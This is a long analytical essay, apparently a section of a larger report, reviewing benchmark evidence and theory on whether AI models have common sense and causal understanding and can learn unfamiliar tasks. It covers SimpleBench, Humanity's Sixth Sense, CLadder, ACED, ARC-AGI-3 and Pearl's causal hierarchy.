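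According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* page, the test has 213 six-option questions, and a model's score is its average over five runs. The human baseline is 83.7%. An early version of the SimpleBench website listed o1-preview, a 2024 model, at 41.7%, and by November 2025 Gemini 3 Pro had reached 76.4%. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* page (2026), a browser company's copy of the leaderboard from 8 September, shows Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6% and GPT-6 Astra at 83.6%. The SimpleBench website's introduction says people outperform every model tested, but it gives the top model's score as 81.9%, which both newer models have passed.

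Fable 5.1's small lead over people could be due to chance. The human baseline comes from nine people who answered 25 questions each, so chance alone could have moved it by about five percentage points in either direction. The more important result is that models went from half the human score to roughly the same score in two years, on questions most of which they couldn't have memorised.

The models may partly have learned to recognise trick questions. Developers can train on similar puzzles, and the standard prompt includes the line "you always pick the most realistic answer", which hints that some options are unrealistic. But even a model that detects a possible trick in a question about a plate needs knowledge of what happens to things on plates. So it now seems more likely that models have acquired a good deal of common sense, at least in writing, than that the tests never required it.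 This is further evidence against the claim that developers must deliberately build in this kind of common sense.

### Scenes instead of sentences

The trophy question is much harder for these models when it is posed as a photograph. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) shows a long library shelf of law journals and asks whether two more white books would fit. They would fit in the existing gaps. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each had three attempts and answered every time that there was too little space.

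The question comes from a test that Elorian built with Scale AI, described in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026). People wrote 3,466 questions about images and short videos. Three rounds of reviewers then removed any that were ambiguous, needed expert knowledge, or had an answer that would be obvious from a sharper close-up, which left 522. Models answer in their own words, and a correct answer must meet every point on a list that a person wrote.

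| Area | Example | People | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time and cause | What happens when someone switches a track by hand | 97.0% | 58.2% |
| Physical and spatial | Whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars | 94.9% | 53.6% |
| Social | Why a person stops running after a bus | 89.1% | 46.1% |
| Context | What the hidden label on a beaker must be, given its neighbours | 89.2% | 55.6% |
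| **All questions** | | **93.1%** | **53.6%** |

Astra scored highest of the 25 models. Choosing questions that reviewers agreed on must have raised the human score somewhat, but that can't explain a forty-point gap. Astra also wasn't getting its answers from the wording, since it scored only 6.6% without the pictures.

Social questions were the hardest area for 21 of the 25 models, though even GPT-4 did well on written tests of everyday moral judgement. A written story usually says who is angry with whom, but someone watching a video has to infer this from faces, distances and timing.

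Guo and colleagues also sorted 8,573 wrong answers by cause. They attribute 53% to perception, even though they tried to leave out questions that tested only eyesight. They attribute another 41% to failing to infer something that wasn't visible, and only 5% to faulty reasoning from the right facts.

In one of Elorian's examples, a photograph shows horses ploughing, and the question is whether certain chains are bearing the weight of the plough. They are, because they are taut. The same three models answered that the chains hang slack and so bear no weight. They misread the picture but reasoned correctly from what they thought it showed, so it would be odd to call this a lack of common sense. Their mistake in the aircraft example is harder to excuse. All three took the people around a parked plane for visitors, but they are crew preparing it, as the open access panels suggest. It's hard to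 separate seeing from understanding here, because part of common sense is knowing which details to look at.

Letting models reason for longer or use tools to manipulate the images helped only a little. Newer models do much better, though. GPT-6 Sol scored 31.2%, and its successor GPT-6.1 Sol scored 46.6% at the same effort setting. The published table predates GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so the gap may already be smaller. The test doesn't establish a permanent limit.

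Other tests cover only physics. The original IntPhys tested whether a model could tell possible events from impossible ones in very basic videos. *IntPhys 2* (2025) uses photorealistic scenes with moving shadows, objects that pass out of sight and sometimes a moving camera, so it is closer to what a person sees. It is not yet clear how the leading models of 2026 do on it, so the physical questions in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* are a better guide to those models for now.

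### Acting on what a system knows

Kocijan and colleagues doubt that any set of short questions could adequately test common sense. They suggest larger tasks, such as following spoken or written instructions to do something new. For the trophy sentence, the obvious next step would be to ask a machine to pack a trophy into one of several boxes.

There is much less evidence of this kind, especially for housework such as clearing a dinner table, which is LeCun's example. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) reported results from AA-Robotics, an early test of whether language models can understand physical situations, plan actions and carry them out. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 79 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 75. These are high scores, but the test is still a research preview and Artificial Analysis is adding harder tasks. We also can't infer from a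 score of 79 how likely a robot would be to finish a whole evening's washing-up. A good household test would have to separate common sense from dexterity, since a robot that drops a glass may only have a poor grip.

### Rare absurd errors

A system can be right nearly all the time and still occasionally make a mistake that no adult would make. At Google DeepMind, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this in *Humanity's First Exam* by writing simple questions on which a failure by a leading model would seem absurd. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another requires listing the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

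Humanity's First Exam has 544 questions in 136 families of four, each with one question and three close variants, so it directly tests how models handle small changes to a question. The five best models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right, but their average falls to 85.8% if a family counts only when the model gets every variant right every time. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that the best result on this stricter measure was 92.4%, by GPT-6.2 Astra.

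This supports Walsh's prediction that people would find trivial things that Astra fails at, even though the version tested is newer than the one he was talking about. But the exam exaggerates how often such failures happen, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once. Only four of the 136 families are about common-sense and physical reasoning, and 73% of the wrong answers were on visual perception, so the exam isn't mainly a test of common sense.

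These errors also look different from the bookshelf errors. The five best models could solve every family when given four attempts, so they had the ability but sometimes failed to use it. People have similar lapses, such as absent-mindedly pouring orange juice into their coffee. On the bookshelf question, three models were tested three times each and all nine answers were that the shelf was full, which suggests that these models lack something.

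If AGI means matching human abilities one by one, a machine's lapses matter only if they are more frequent than people's. The exam doesn't settle whether they are. Kelly and colleagues chose tasks that most people can do, but that doesn't establish how often a person would get a whole family of tasks right several times in a row. A consistent failure is much more serious under this definition, because it suggests that one of the abilities is missing.

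If AGI means outperforming people at paid work, even occasional lapses can count against a system. A system with a 97% chance of getting each step of a job right has only about a 54% chance of completing twenty steps without a mistake. If nobody notices the mistakes, a firm could not let the system handle its accounts unsupervised, however good its average performance. But if the system catches its own mistakes, or a person can check the result in a minute, the lapses only make it more expensive to use.

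Lapses are also easier to deal with. A user can ask the same question several times and take the most common answer. This won't work for consistent failures, and asking a different model may not work either. Guo and colleagues found that, on questions at least five models got wrong, typically about 80% of those models had failed for the same reason. A warehouse that used one model to check another's reading of its cameras could easily get two reports that a shelf was full when it still had room.

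## Whether causal understanding can be learned without experiments

A person can see that a shelf has room for two more books without knowing that it would collapse under an anvil. The mathematics behind Pearl's argument about passive observation is sound, but it limits language models much less than it seems to. Taken at face value, the argument would mean that a system trained on text has a permanent gap in its causal understanding.

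### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl sorts questions about causes into three levels, known as the ladder of causation. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, match them to seeing, doing and imagining:

- **Association** is about what one observation tells us about another. Do people who take aspirin have more headaches than people who don't?
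- **Intervention** is about what an action would change. If this patient takes an aspirin, will her headache go away?
- **Counterfactuals** are about what would have happened if something had been different. She took the aspirin and the headache went away, but would it have gone anyway?

P(Y | X) is the probability of Y among the cases where X is true. P(Y | do(X)) is the probability of Y if someone makes X true in every case, regardless of what would normally determine X. X can be associated with a higher probability of Y even when making X true lowers that probability.

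Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, half of them severely ill and half mildly ill. Its doctors treat 80% of the severe patients and 20% of the mild ones, with these results:

| Group | Patients | Recovered | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, treated | 400 | 200 | 50% |
| Severe, untreated | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Mild, treated | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| Mild, untreated | 400 | 320 | 80% |

Recovery rates were ten percentage points higher with the treatment among both severe and mild patients. The treatment looks harmful only when the two groups are combined. Of the 500 treated patients, 200 + 90 = 290 recovered, so P(recovery | treated) is 58%. Of the 500 untreated patients, 40 + 320 = 360 recovered, so P(recovery | untreated) is 72%. Treated patients do worse overall only because the doctors mostly treat severe patients.

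P(recovery | do(treated)) is the recovery rate if the hospital treated everyone. Half the patients would still be severe, because treatment doesn't change how ill they were beforehand. 50% of the 500 severe patients would recover, and 90% of the 500 mild ones, which is 250 + 450 = 700 out of 1,000, or 70%. If the hospital treated nobody, 40% of the severe patients and 80% of the mild ones would recover, which is 200 + 400 = 600, or 60%. So treating everyone would raise the recovery rate from 60% to 70%.

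In symbols, with *z* standing for severity and Σ meaning "add up over severe and mild":

P(recovery | treated) = Σ P(recovery | treated, *z*) × P(*z* | treated)

P(recovery | do(treated)) = Σ P(recovery | treated, *z*) × P(*z*)

The formulas differ only in how they weight the groups. The association formula uses the mix of patients the doctors chose to treat, 80% of whom were severe cases, while the intervention formula uses the mix in the whole hospital.

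Counterfactual questions are harder still, because even an experiment may not settle them. Suppose a severe patient went untreated and did not recover, and we want to know whether treatment would have saved him. Out of 100 patients like him, 40 recover without treatment and 50 with it. The treatment might save 10 people and harm no one, in which case it would have saved 10 of the 60 who don't recover on their own. Or it might save 50 people and stop the 40 who would have recovered without it from recovering, in which case it would have saved 50 of those 60. An experiment would give the same figures in both cases, because nobody can be both treated and untreated. The chance that treatment would have saved him could therefore be anywhere from 17% to 83%.

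### The causal hierarchy theorem

The hospital calculation relied on two assumptions that aren't in the table. It assumed that each patient's case was severe or mild before treatment, and that nothing other than severity affected both who got the treatment and who recovered.

Suppose instead that the doctors picked patients at random, that nurses recorded severity a week later, and that the treatment made many people worse. Every number in the table could be the same. But treating everyone would leave 80% of the patients severely ill, and only 58% would recover, compared with 72% if the hospital treated nobody. Nobody could tell from the records alone which story is true.

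Bareinboim and colleagues' causal hierarchy theorem generalizes this point. For almost any causal system, complete data from one level of the ladder still leave some questions at the levels above unanswered. "Almost any" means that a system drawn at random has zero probability of being an exception. Between seeing and doing there are no exceptions, because for every system there is another that looks identical to an observer but responds differently to some action. The proof covers systems with finitely many variables and no causal loops. In *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, Ibeling and Icard (2021) reached a similar result using different mathematics.

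Bareinboim and colleagues warn that the theorem does not rule out causal conclusions from observation in general. Given the right assumption about severity, the hospital's records were enough to work out the effect of treating everyone without an experiment. The theorem also does not restrict the source of such an assumption, which could be a programmer, an earlier trial or a medical textbook.

### Reading about other people's experiments

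When a medical journal reports that doctors gave a drug to randomly chosen patients and that more of them recovered, it is reporting an intervention. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, point out that reading a scientific paper instead of writing it does not make its data merely observational. Text contains many such reports, including people's accounts of how they tracked down a bug in a program. A model that learns only from text therefore learns passively, but its data include the results of other people's interventions.

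Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, call this a "loop hole" in the hierarchy theorem, but they draw a less favourable conclusion from it. A learner could discover that air gets colder with altitude from measurements in many cities and mountain ranges, or it could read the fact on Wikipedia. They think the measurements can lead to understanding, while the article only lets the learner recite the fact. They conjecture that a language model answers a causal question correctly only when its training text contained the fact and the model picked up a correlation between the question and the answer. They conclude that such models "are not causal", however often they are right.

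This seems too strict a standard for understanding. Most people know that smoking causes lung cancer only because somebody told them. The conjecture is also very hard to test, since Zečević and colleagues admit that tracing an answer back to the training text is at best "fiendishly difficult". Their experiments mainly checked whether models gave right answers. GPT-3 correctly answered 9 of 20 questions like "If A causes B and B causes C, does A cause C?", and GPT-4 correctly answered all 20. They suspected that GPT-4 had trained on their published questions, but could not check.

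More important for AGI, the conjecture implies that a causal parrot should fail on any system that nobody has described.

Lampinen and colleagues tested something close to this. In their simplest experiment, five variables, A to E, affected one another according to a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. The graph changed every round. An expert program first changed each variable in turn to see which others changed, then used the results to raise one chosen variable as high as it could. A neural network learned only by imitating recordings of this expert, without taking any actions itself. D never affected E in the recordings, even indirectly.

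The researchers then let the network act in new graphs, including some where D was the strongest influence on E. It carried out the experiments, found the link and used it to earn nearly the highest possible reward. Its choices were much closer to the expert's than those of simpler rules, such as going by correlations.

They also tested Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text, on a game described in words. Objects differ in colour, shape and texture, and one of these properties determines which object wins a reward. The player can alter objects to find out which property matters. The prompt contained four worked examples in which the property that mattered was always one of the same two, and Chinchilla then had to play a round in which the third property mattered. It succeeded, but only when the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning.

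So a system can learn how to look for causes by watching or reading, much as a student might from lab reports. It still has to act to find out about an unfamiliar system, as one would expect from the hierarchy theorem, and Lampinen and colleagues confirmed that their network couldn't do this by observation alone. But a model that can run programs or change settings after its training is able to act. The greater worry is that their graphs were small and their expert never made a mistake, whereas the experimenters a model reads about on the internet make many. Lampinen and colleagues expect training that includes real actions to work better, and developers now do a good deal of this when they train models by reinforcement learning.

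### Why a capable agent needs causal knowledge

None of this shows that a machine needs causal knowledge, but two theorems by researchers at Google DeepMind imply that a sufficiently capable agent does, and that correlations and rules of thumb would not be enough, however many it had.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that has to keep making good decisions when its environment changes. Suppose a planner at the hospital predicts what share of treated patients will recover. As long as the doctors choose patients in the usual way, the share is 58%, and the planner needs only the correlation to predict it. If the hospital starts treating everyone, the share rises to 70%. If an outbreak then leaves 90% of patients severely ill, it falls to 54%. A planner who predicts every case like this correctly must have information about how severity,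 treatment and recovery affect one another.

The proof works backwards from the agent's decisions to the causal model. The researcher asks what the agent would do under many changes, and under mixtures of them, such as a 30% chance of one change and a 70% chance of another. The agent's best decision switches at certain mixtures, and those mixtures are enough to determine which variables cause which, and how strongly. If the agent always makes the best decision, the recovered model is exact. If its decisions fall slightly short of the best, the error in the model grows in proportion to the shortfall, and some weak causal links may be missing.

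The theorem has several assumptions:

- The agent knows what has changed but gets no further training.
- Its decision doesn't affect the environment, just as the planner's forecast doesn't affect who recovers. Richens and Everitt expect that the theorem could do without this one.
- Different environments call for different decisions, since otherwise the agent could always do the same thing.
- The agent copes with every "local" change, meaning any way of resetting or shifting a variable that doesn't depend on the others.

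The result also holds only for "almost all" environments, because in a few finely tuned ones a cause can change without affecting which decision is best.

No human doctor could cope with every local change. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer changes to have correspondingly less complete causal knowledge. They haven't proved this, but it seems plausible and would describe people quite well.

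Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, look at an agent that pursues many goals in an environment that stays the same. The environment has a finite number of states, and each action leads to each possible next state with some probability P. A world model here is an estimate of all these probabilities. The agent can handle goals with up to *n* steps, and its chance of success is never less than (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. The theorem is that anyone who can see how the agent responds to different goals can estimate every P with an error of at most

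√( 2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Suppose a robot's push opens a sticky door half the time (P = 0.5) and δ = 0.1. If the robot can handle goals with 11 steps, the estimate could be off by up to 24 percentage points. If it can handle 101 steps, the estimate could be off by up to about 7 points. Agents that can pursue longer goals therefore need more accurate world models.

The estimate comes from giving the agent a choice. Someone might tell the robot to push the door 100 times and make it open either at most 30 times or more than 30 times. A competent robot will aim for "more than 30". As the number rises from 30 to 60, the robot will switch to "at most" somewhere near 50, because the door opens about half the time. The robot couldn't choose well without information about the door.

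This theorem assumes that the agent can see the whole state of its environment, that the environment's rules never change, and that the agent can always get from any state to any other. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment. The theorem does not cover agents that pursue only the immediate result of their next action, and Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind might need no world model. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, they trained agents that violated the theorem's competence assumption by failing completely at some goals. The researchers could still extract models from these agents that were accurate on average.

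A world model in this sense contains less than a full causal model. Suppose a switch starts a fan and a lamp at the same moment. An agent that knows this can turn both on. But it may not know whether the lamp draws its power from the fan, and so whether the lamp would still work if someone removed the fan. Richens and colleagues show that coping with changes to an environment takes strictly more knowledge than reaching new goals in the same environment.

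Together the theorems are strong evidence that AGI would need causal knowledge in practice. On almost any definition, AGI would have to carry out long tasks and cope with new conditions, and a system with no causal knowledge would fail at one or the other. How much causal knowledge a system needs depends on how reliable it has to be.

The theorems apply to any agent that performs well enough, whatever its architecture or training, so an ordinary neural network could have the causal knowledge they require without anyone writing a causal graph into it. Training on many varied tasks would push a network towards causal knowledge, because it couldn't do well without it. This somewhat weakens the argument that developers must build causal structure in. However, the theorems don't guarantee that training will succeed. If the two stories about the hospital fit a system's experience equally well,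 making the system larger won't let it reliably predict what happens when the hospital changes its policy.

Richens and colleagues see their result as a reason to build explicit world models, since an agent has to learn a world model anyway and an explicit one is easier to inspect and plan with. This may be good engineering advice, but it is an argument that explicit models are the best approach, not that they are the only one.

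The theorems show that an agent "contains" a causal model only in the sense that someone could work one out from its choices. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems don't show that the agent consults such a model when it decides what to do. A giant list of responses like Block's would also satisfy them. Anyone who thinks that AGI must by definition reason explicitly about causes can therefore accept both theorems and remain unconvinced.

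### Written tests of causal reasoning

CLadder, from 2023, was for several years the best-known test of causal reasoning in language models. A program generates a causal graph and some probabilities, then turns them into a short story with a yes-or-no question from one of the three levels of Pearl's ladder. Because the program can keep producing new questions, memorising old ones shouldn't help. The first models tested scored slightly above chance, and current reasoning models often score over 90%.

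Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* that these scores are very weak evidence of causal reasoning. Many of the questions about interventions can be answered correctly by comparing the first two probabilities in the text and checking whether the question asks about an increase or a decrease. This shortcut gives the wrong answer for the hospital's 72% and 58%. A random forest, a simple method that combines many decision trees, scored 87% using only superficial features of the text.

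Language models may well have learned the same shortcuts, because copies of CLadder are widely available online. Clarke and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Maasch and colleagues in which OpenAI's o4-mini produced CLadder-style answers without being asked for them. Clarke and colleagues also removed information needed to calculate the answers properly. Without the background and the causal graph, the accuracy of five leading models fell by at most 4.2 percentage points. Without probabilities, the answers were impossible to calculate, yet the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. GPT-5.2 answered one question correctly in all 100 attempts, but almost never did so after the researchers deleted "hard" from "hard-working".

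This is convincing evidence that a model can do well on CLadder without causal reasoning, but weaker evidence that the models can't reason about causes, since a model that can do the calculation may also guess well when half the question is missing. Clarke and colleagues add that leading models scored only 49% to 52% on CounterBench, a similar test made by other people, where guessing would score about 50%. But the random forest they had trained on CLadder scored 79% on CounterBench, so CounterBench seems to have shortcuts too, and it's hard to know what the low scores mean.

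### Tests in which models choose the experiments

A better test is to give a model an unfamiliar system and let it experiment, which is also closer to what the theorems are about. Several groups have built such tests since 2025. *CausaLab* (2026), for example, creates a new hidden causal model for every attempt, so the AI model being tested can't succeed by repeating facts it has read.

Language models did poorly in early tests that let them choose experiments. In a 2025 study by Gupta and colleagues, models chose experiments on genes and molecules, and shuffling the results they received barely changed their performance. *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026) tested whether models could work out a causal graph from observations and a limited number of interventions. Scores reflected how many of the true arrows a model found and how many of its proposed arrows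 were correct. A classical statistical method combined with a simple rule for choosing interventions scored 42.7%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 31.7%, and GPT-5.4 scored 22.9%, which was slightly worse than a random graph. But these models are no longer the best available, and Deb and colleagues present their results as a check on the benchmark rather than a verdict on language models.

*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative test so far, and it was used on much stronger models. In its main part, the model has to find out why the output of a greenhouse, data centre or similar system has fallen, and recommend a fix. The system has about 25 controls, and the model can run 15 experiments. Each experiment either records the system as it is or changes any combination of controls on a new batch of 400 units.

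The names and units are realistic, but the program that creates each system randomly selects which controls matter, so reading about greenhouses doesn't help much. Each system also contains a trap for anyone who relies on correlations. In some, for instance, one control improves the reported output but not the real output. To pass, the model must find a fix that achieves at least 90% of the best possible improvement and give a mostly correct account of the causes.

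GPT-6 Astra passed 43% of the time, GPT-6.1 Sol 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the models with publicly available weights passed less than 4% of the time. Chen and colleagues did not test Anthropic's more capable Fable models. They also recorded how far each investigation got. These are the figures for the first run of the three leading models, and Sol did unusually well in that run:

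| Stage reached | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested a control that acts on the cause, by itself | 94% | 91% | 59% |
| Tested it in the direction that helps | 89% | 87% | 44% |
| Tried a fix that works | 50% | 44% | 39% |
| Recommended a fix that works | 50% | 50% | 39% |
| Also explained the causes | 41% | 43% | 17% |

Astra and Sol usually found a control that mattered. Most of their failures came after that, because they chose the wrong dose or didn't change another control that also needed changing. No model fixed more than 6% of the systems with two independent causes, or more than 6% of those where a treatment helped some units and harmed others. But agents that had tried a working fix then recommended it 95% of the time, so these models do respond to the results of their experiments.

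Random choices of controls and doses fixed about 13% of the systems, while Astra averaged 53% over three runs. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that language models only recite causal facts, because there were none about these systems to recite. But a simple script, which ranked the controls by their correlation with the output and then tested them, fixed 51%. A high rate of successful fixes therefore doesn't require much causal understanding from the machine. However, a person had supplied the script's good strategy, whereas Astra had to devise its own, and the script was bad at explaining the causes. Chen and colleagues compare the models with procedures like this one and not with people, so it isn't clear how well Astra would do against an experienced engineer.

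Models did much better when they didn't have to decide what to investigate. In another part of ACED, the model is told which cause and effect to look at and only has to collect and interpret the evidence. Nine of the 17 models tested got at least 96% of the basic questions right. Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the best on harder questions of this type, but it almost never repaired a failing system. Interpreting causal evidence and knowing which evidence to look for seem to be different skills, and a written exam mostly tests the first. ARC Prize's puzzle games also depend heavily on exploration.

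Some of the failures have little to do with causal reasoning. In the standard version of the test, a model is given only its latest result and its own notes, though it can also run programs on the stored data. When Chen and colleagues gave Astra and Sol the whole history of their investigations, Astra's pass rate rose from 41% to 56%, while Sol's didn't change.

If language models are weakest at choosing experiments, another program could do that for them. *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026) describes such a system, in which the language model answers only simple questions, such as whether one variable would change if someone set another to a certain value. A separate program chooses questions whose answers would differ between the possible causal graphs, and uses the replies to update the probability of each graph. The researchers tested the system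 on an extended version of Corr2Cause, an older benchmark about which causal claims follow from a set of correlations. It beat language models trained specifically for the task by an average of 24% on problems with up to 24 variables. The system is a hybrid much like those that Marcus and Davis recommend, but its success may not be evidence that causal structure has to be built in, because the extra program is fairly simple and a language model that can write code might be able to write it for itself.

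## Whether AI can learn an unfamiliar task unaided

The models in ACED had to choose their own experiments, but they knew which output had fallen and what would count as fixing it. Players of ARC Prize's puzzle games get less help. They learn from the prompt only that they are playing a game and should win, and they have to work out everything else by playing. The games, which are the third version of the ARC-AGI test series, allow an unusually direct comparison of how much practice people and machines need at something new to both.

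### From puzzles to games

Version 1, which Chollet introduced in 2019, consists of static puzzles on grids of coloured cells. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after some change. The player must infer the rule, such as "fill every closed shape with red", and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorising old ones shouldn't help. Version 2, from March 2025, keeps the format but uses rules with several steps and shapes that work as symbols. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's technical report, people take about 30 seconds on average to solve a version 1 puzzle and about 300 seconds for a version 2 puzzle.

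Models that only predict text did badly on version 1 of ARC-AGI, however large they grew. Scores rose once models could reason at length before answering. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported that a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% in December 2024, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed several models at 98.5% on version 1 and GPT-6.2 at 95.8% on version 2.

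ARC Prize suspects that part of this progress came from preparation, deliberate or not. A developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the correct ones, which makes the test puzzles less unfamiliar. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 on version 2, the model's reasoning included "Green (3)", which is the number the puzzles use for green, although nobody had told the model this.

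### How the games work

ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026 and has 135 games, of which 110 are private. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours, and nothing changes until the player acts. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, click on a cell or undo the last move.

Suppose someone presses a key and a blue square moves left. She tries the other keys and finds that the square stops at grey cells (exploring). She concludes that she controls the square and that grey cells are walls (modelling). An outline in one corner is the same size as the square, so she guesses that she should fill it (inferring the goal). Then she works out a route (planning). If she fills the outline and nothing happens, her guess was wrong and she has to look for another goal.

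The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green meaning "go". The games rely only on basic knowledge, such as that objects persist, that things can fall or bounce, and that some things pursue goals. To check that two games were really different, the designers tested whether one program less than half as long as two separate solutions could solve both. Each game starts with an easy level that serves as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player learned earlier.

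### Scoring against people

To score well, an AI must finish a level in few actions. If a typical person needs *h* actions and the AI needs *a*, the AI scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level, up to a cap slightly above 100%. By this formula, an AI that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 would score 1%, but ARC Prize stops the run if the AI uses more than five times as many actions as the typical person.

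Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. If an AI matches people on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions as people do on the fourth and never finishes the fifth, it scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × ¼ + 0) / 15, or about 47%.

The human figures come from members of the public who each saw a game once, at a testing centre in San Francisco. ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, but this means only that at least two of the ten or so people who tried each game finished it. For the 25 public games, the counts in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* add up to 145 finishes in 342 attempts, or 42%. The typical person in the formula is the median player among those who *completed* the level, so people who got stuck don't lower the standard. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*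 (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games, so a machine that scores 100% is doing much better than the average tester.

### The scores of 2026

When the games came out, no leading model scored above 1%. Soon afterwards, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Eight months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%. The table gives scores on 55 of the private games, using two harnesses. The first-column figures for the last three models come from the December report by Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*.

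| Model | Month | Keeps only its own notes | Keeps its reasoning between moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

A model can do well on the older puzzles and still do badly on the games. Inkling 2 Small, a November model from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on the version 2 puzzles and 2.6% on the version 3 games. ACED showed a similar gap between interpreting evidence and finding it.

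### What the gap between the two setups shows

ARC Prize's Standard harness gives all models the same simple interface. It discards a model's private reasoning after every move, so the model has to choose what to write down for later. In the Provider Adapter harness, the model developer's own software keeps the reasoning and summarises it when it gets too long.

Astra had the same weights in both harnesses, so the 37-point gap can't come from an inability to work out the rules. The model seems to have scored lower with notes because they were a poor replacement for its own train of thought. Keeping the full record was also cheaper, since the model didn't have to interpret the game afresh on each turn. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* puts the cost at $18,817 for the 99.9% run with the full record and $26,098 for the 62.7% run with notes.

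Both the model and the harness contributed to Astra's score, although the headline of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes it to the harness alone. In July OpenAI had tried the same two settings, preserved reasoning and summaries, on GPT-5.6 Sol. They raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, a large improvement but still far below Astra's score on harder games. With the Standard harness, OpenAI's best score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in about eight weeks. As Constantin points out, the widely quoted comparison of 99.9% with 7.8% attributes both improvements to the model.

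The adapter allows a fairer comparison with the people at the testing centre, because they also kept their memories from one move to the next. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. The lower score is more relevant to whether a model can learn a job from notes, because it depends on what the model itself selects to write down.

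Neither harness contains advice about how to play, which matters because a harness can hold a lot of its designers' intelligence. ARC Prize asked researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games and then tried them on the others. One of these, from Duke University, raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another game, bp35. ARC Prize concluded in *ARC-AGI-3* that success with such harnesses does not carry over to unseen games. That may be right, but bp35 is a hard game to judge by, since only 2 of the 14 people who tried it finished.

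### How much practice Astra needed

With the adapter and at its highest effort setting, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The best models tend to play about as efficiently as people once they have understood a game. ARC Prize had expected that even an AI that could finish the games would have to explore much more than people do.

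A decade earlier, DQN had practised Frostbite for hundreds of times as long as a professional and still played far worse. It is no longer generally true that machines need vastly more practice than people at an unfamiliar task. Whether they do depends a great deal on the machine and the task.

However, the score counts only moves, so a model can use any amount of computation between them without penalty. Astra used few moves but a lot of computation. Its most efficient run cost $17,332 for 55 games, or about $315 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, plus a small bonus for finishing.

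Unlike Chollet's measure of intelligence, the score also doesn't adjust for the knowledge and experience each player had before the first move. ARC Prize only tries to limit how much these help, by designing games unlike anything players have seen.

Some researchers have tried training models with almost none of the head start. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small network of the same general type as an LLM. It starts with random weights and trains only on about a thousand puzzles, including the worked examples from the test puzzles but not their answers. It scored 44% on version 1 but only 7% on version 2. By December, Faisal reports, a model with 76 million weights, also trained from scratch, had reached 35.69% on version 2. GPT-3 had more than 2,000 times as many weights. These small networks can only solve the puzzles, but they show that a machine can learn to infer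 simple rules without first training on internet text.

### Symbols that nobody built in

Astra's notes help to explain its success. It wrote down the rules and state of each game in a dense shorthand, partly algebra and partly code. For example, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" means that on turn 5 the player is at (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west. Another note, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", is a plan for changing the lengths of two moving parts, which are numbered by colour. Other models had written similar notes, but ARC Prize found Astra's unusually precise.

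In a separate trial, Astra could also write and run programs. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and one to predict where the patrols would go. It wrote another to compare its predictions with what happened on the screen. This trial therefore measures the model and its software together, while the people at the testing centre had no such tools.

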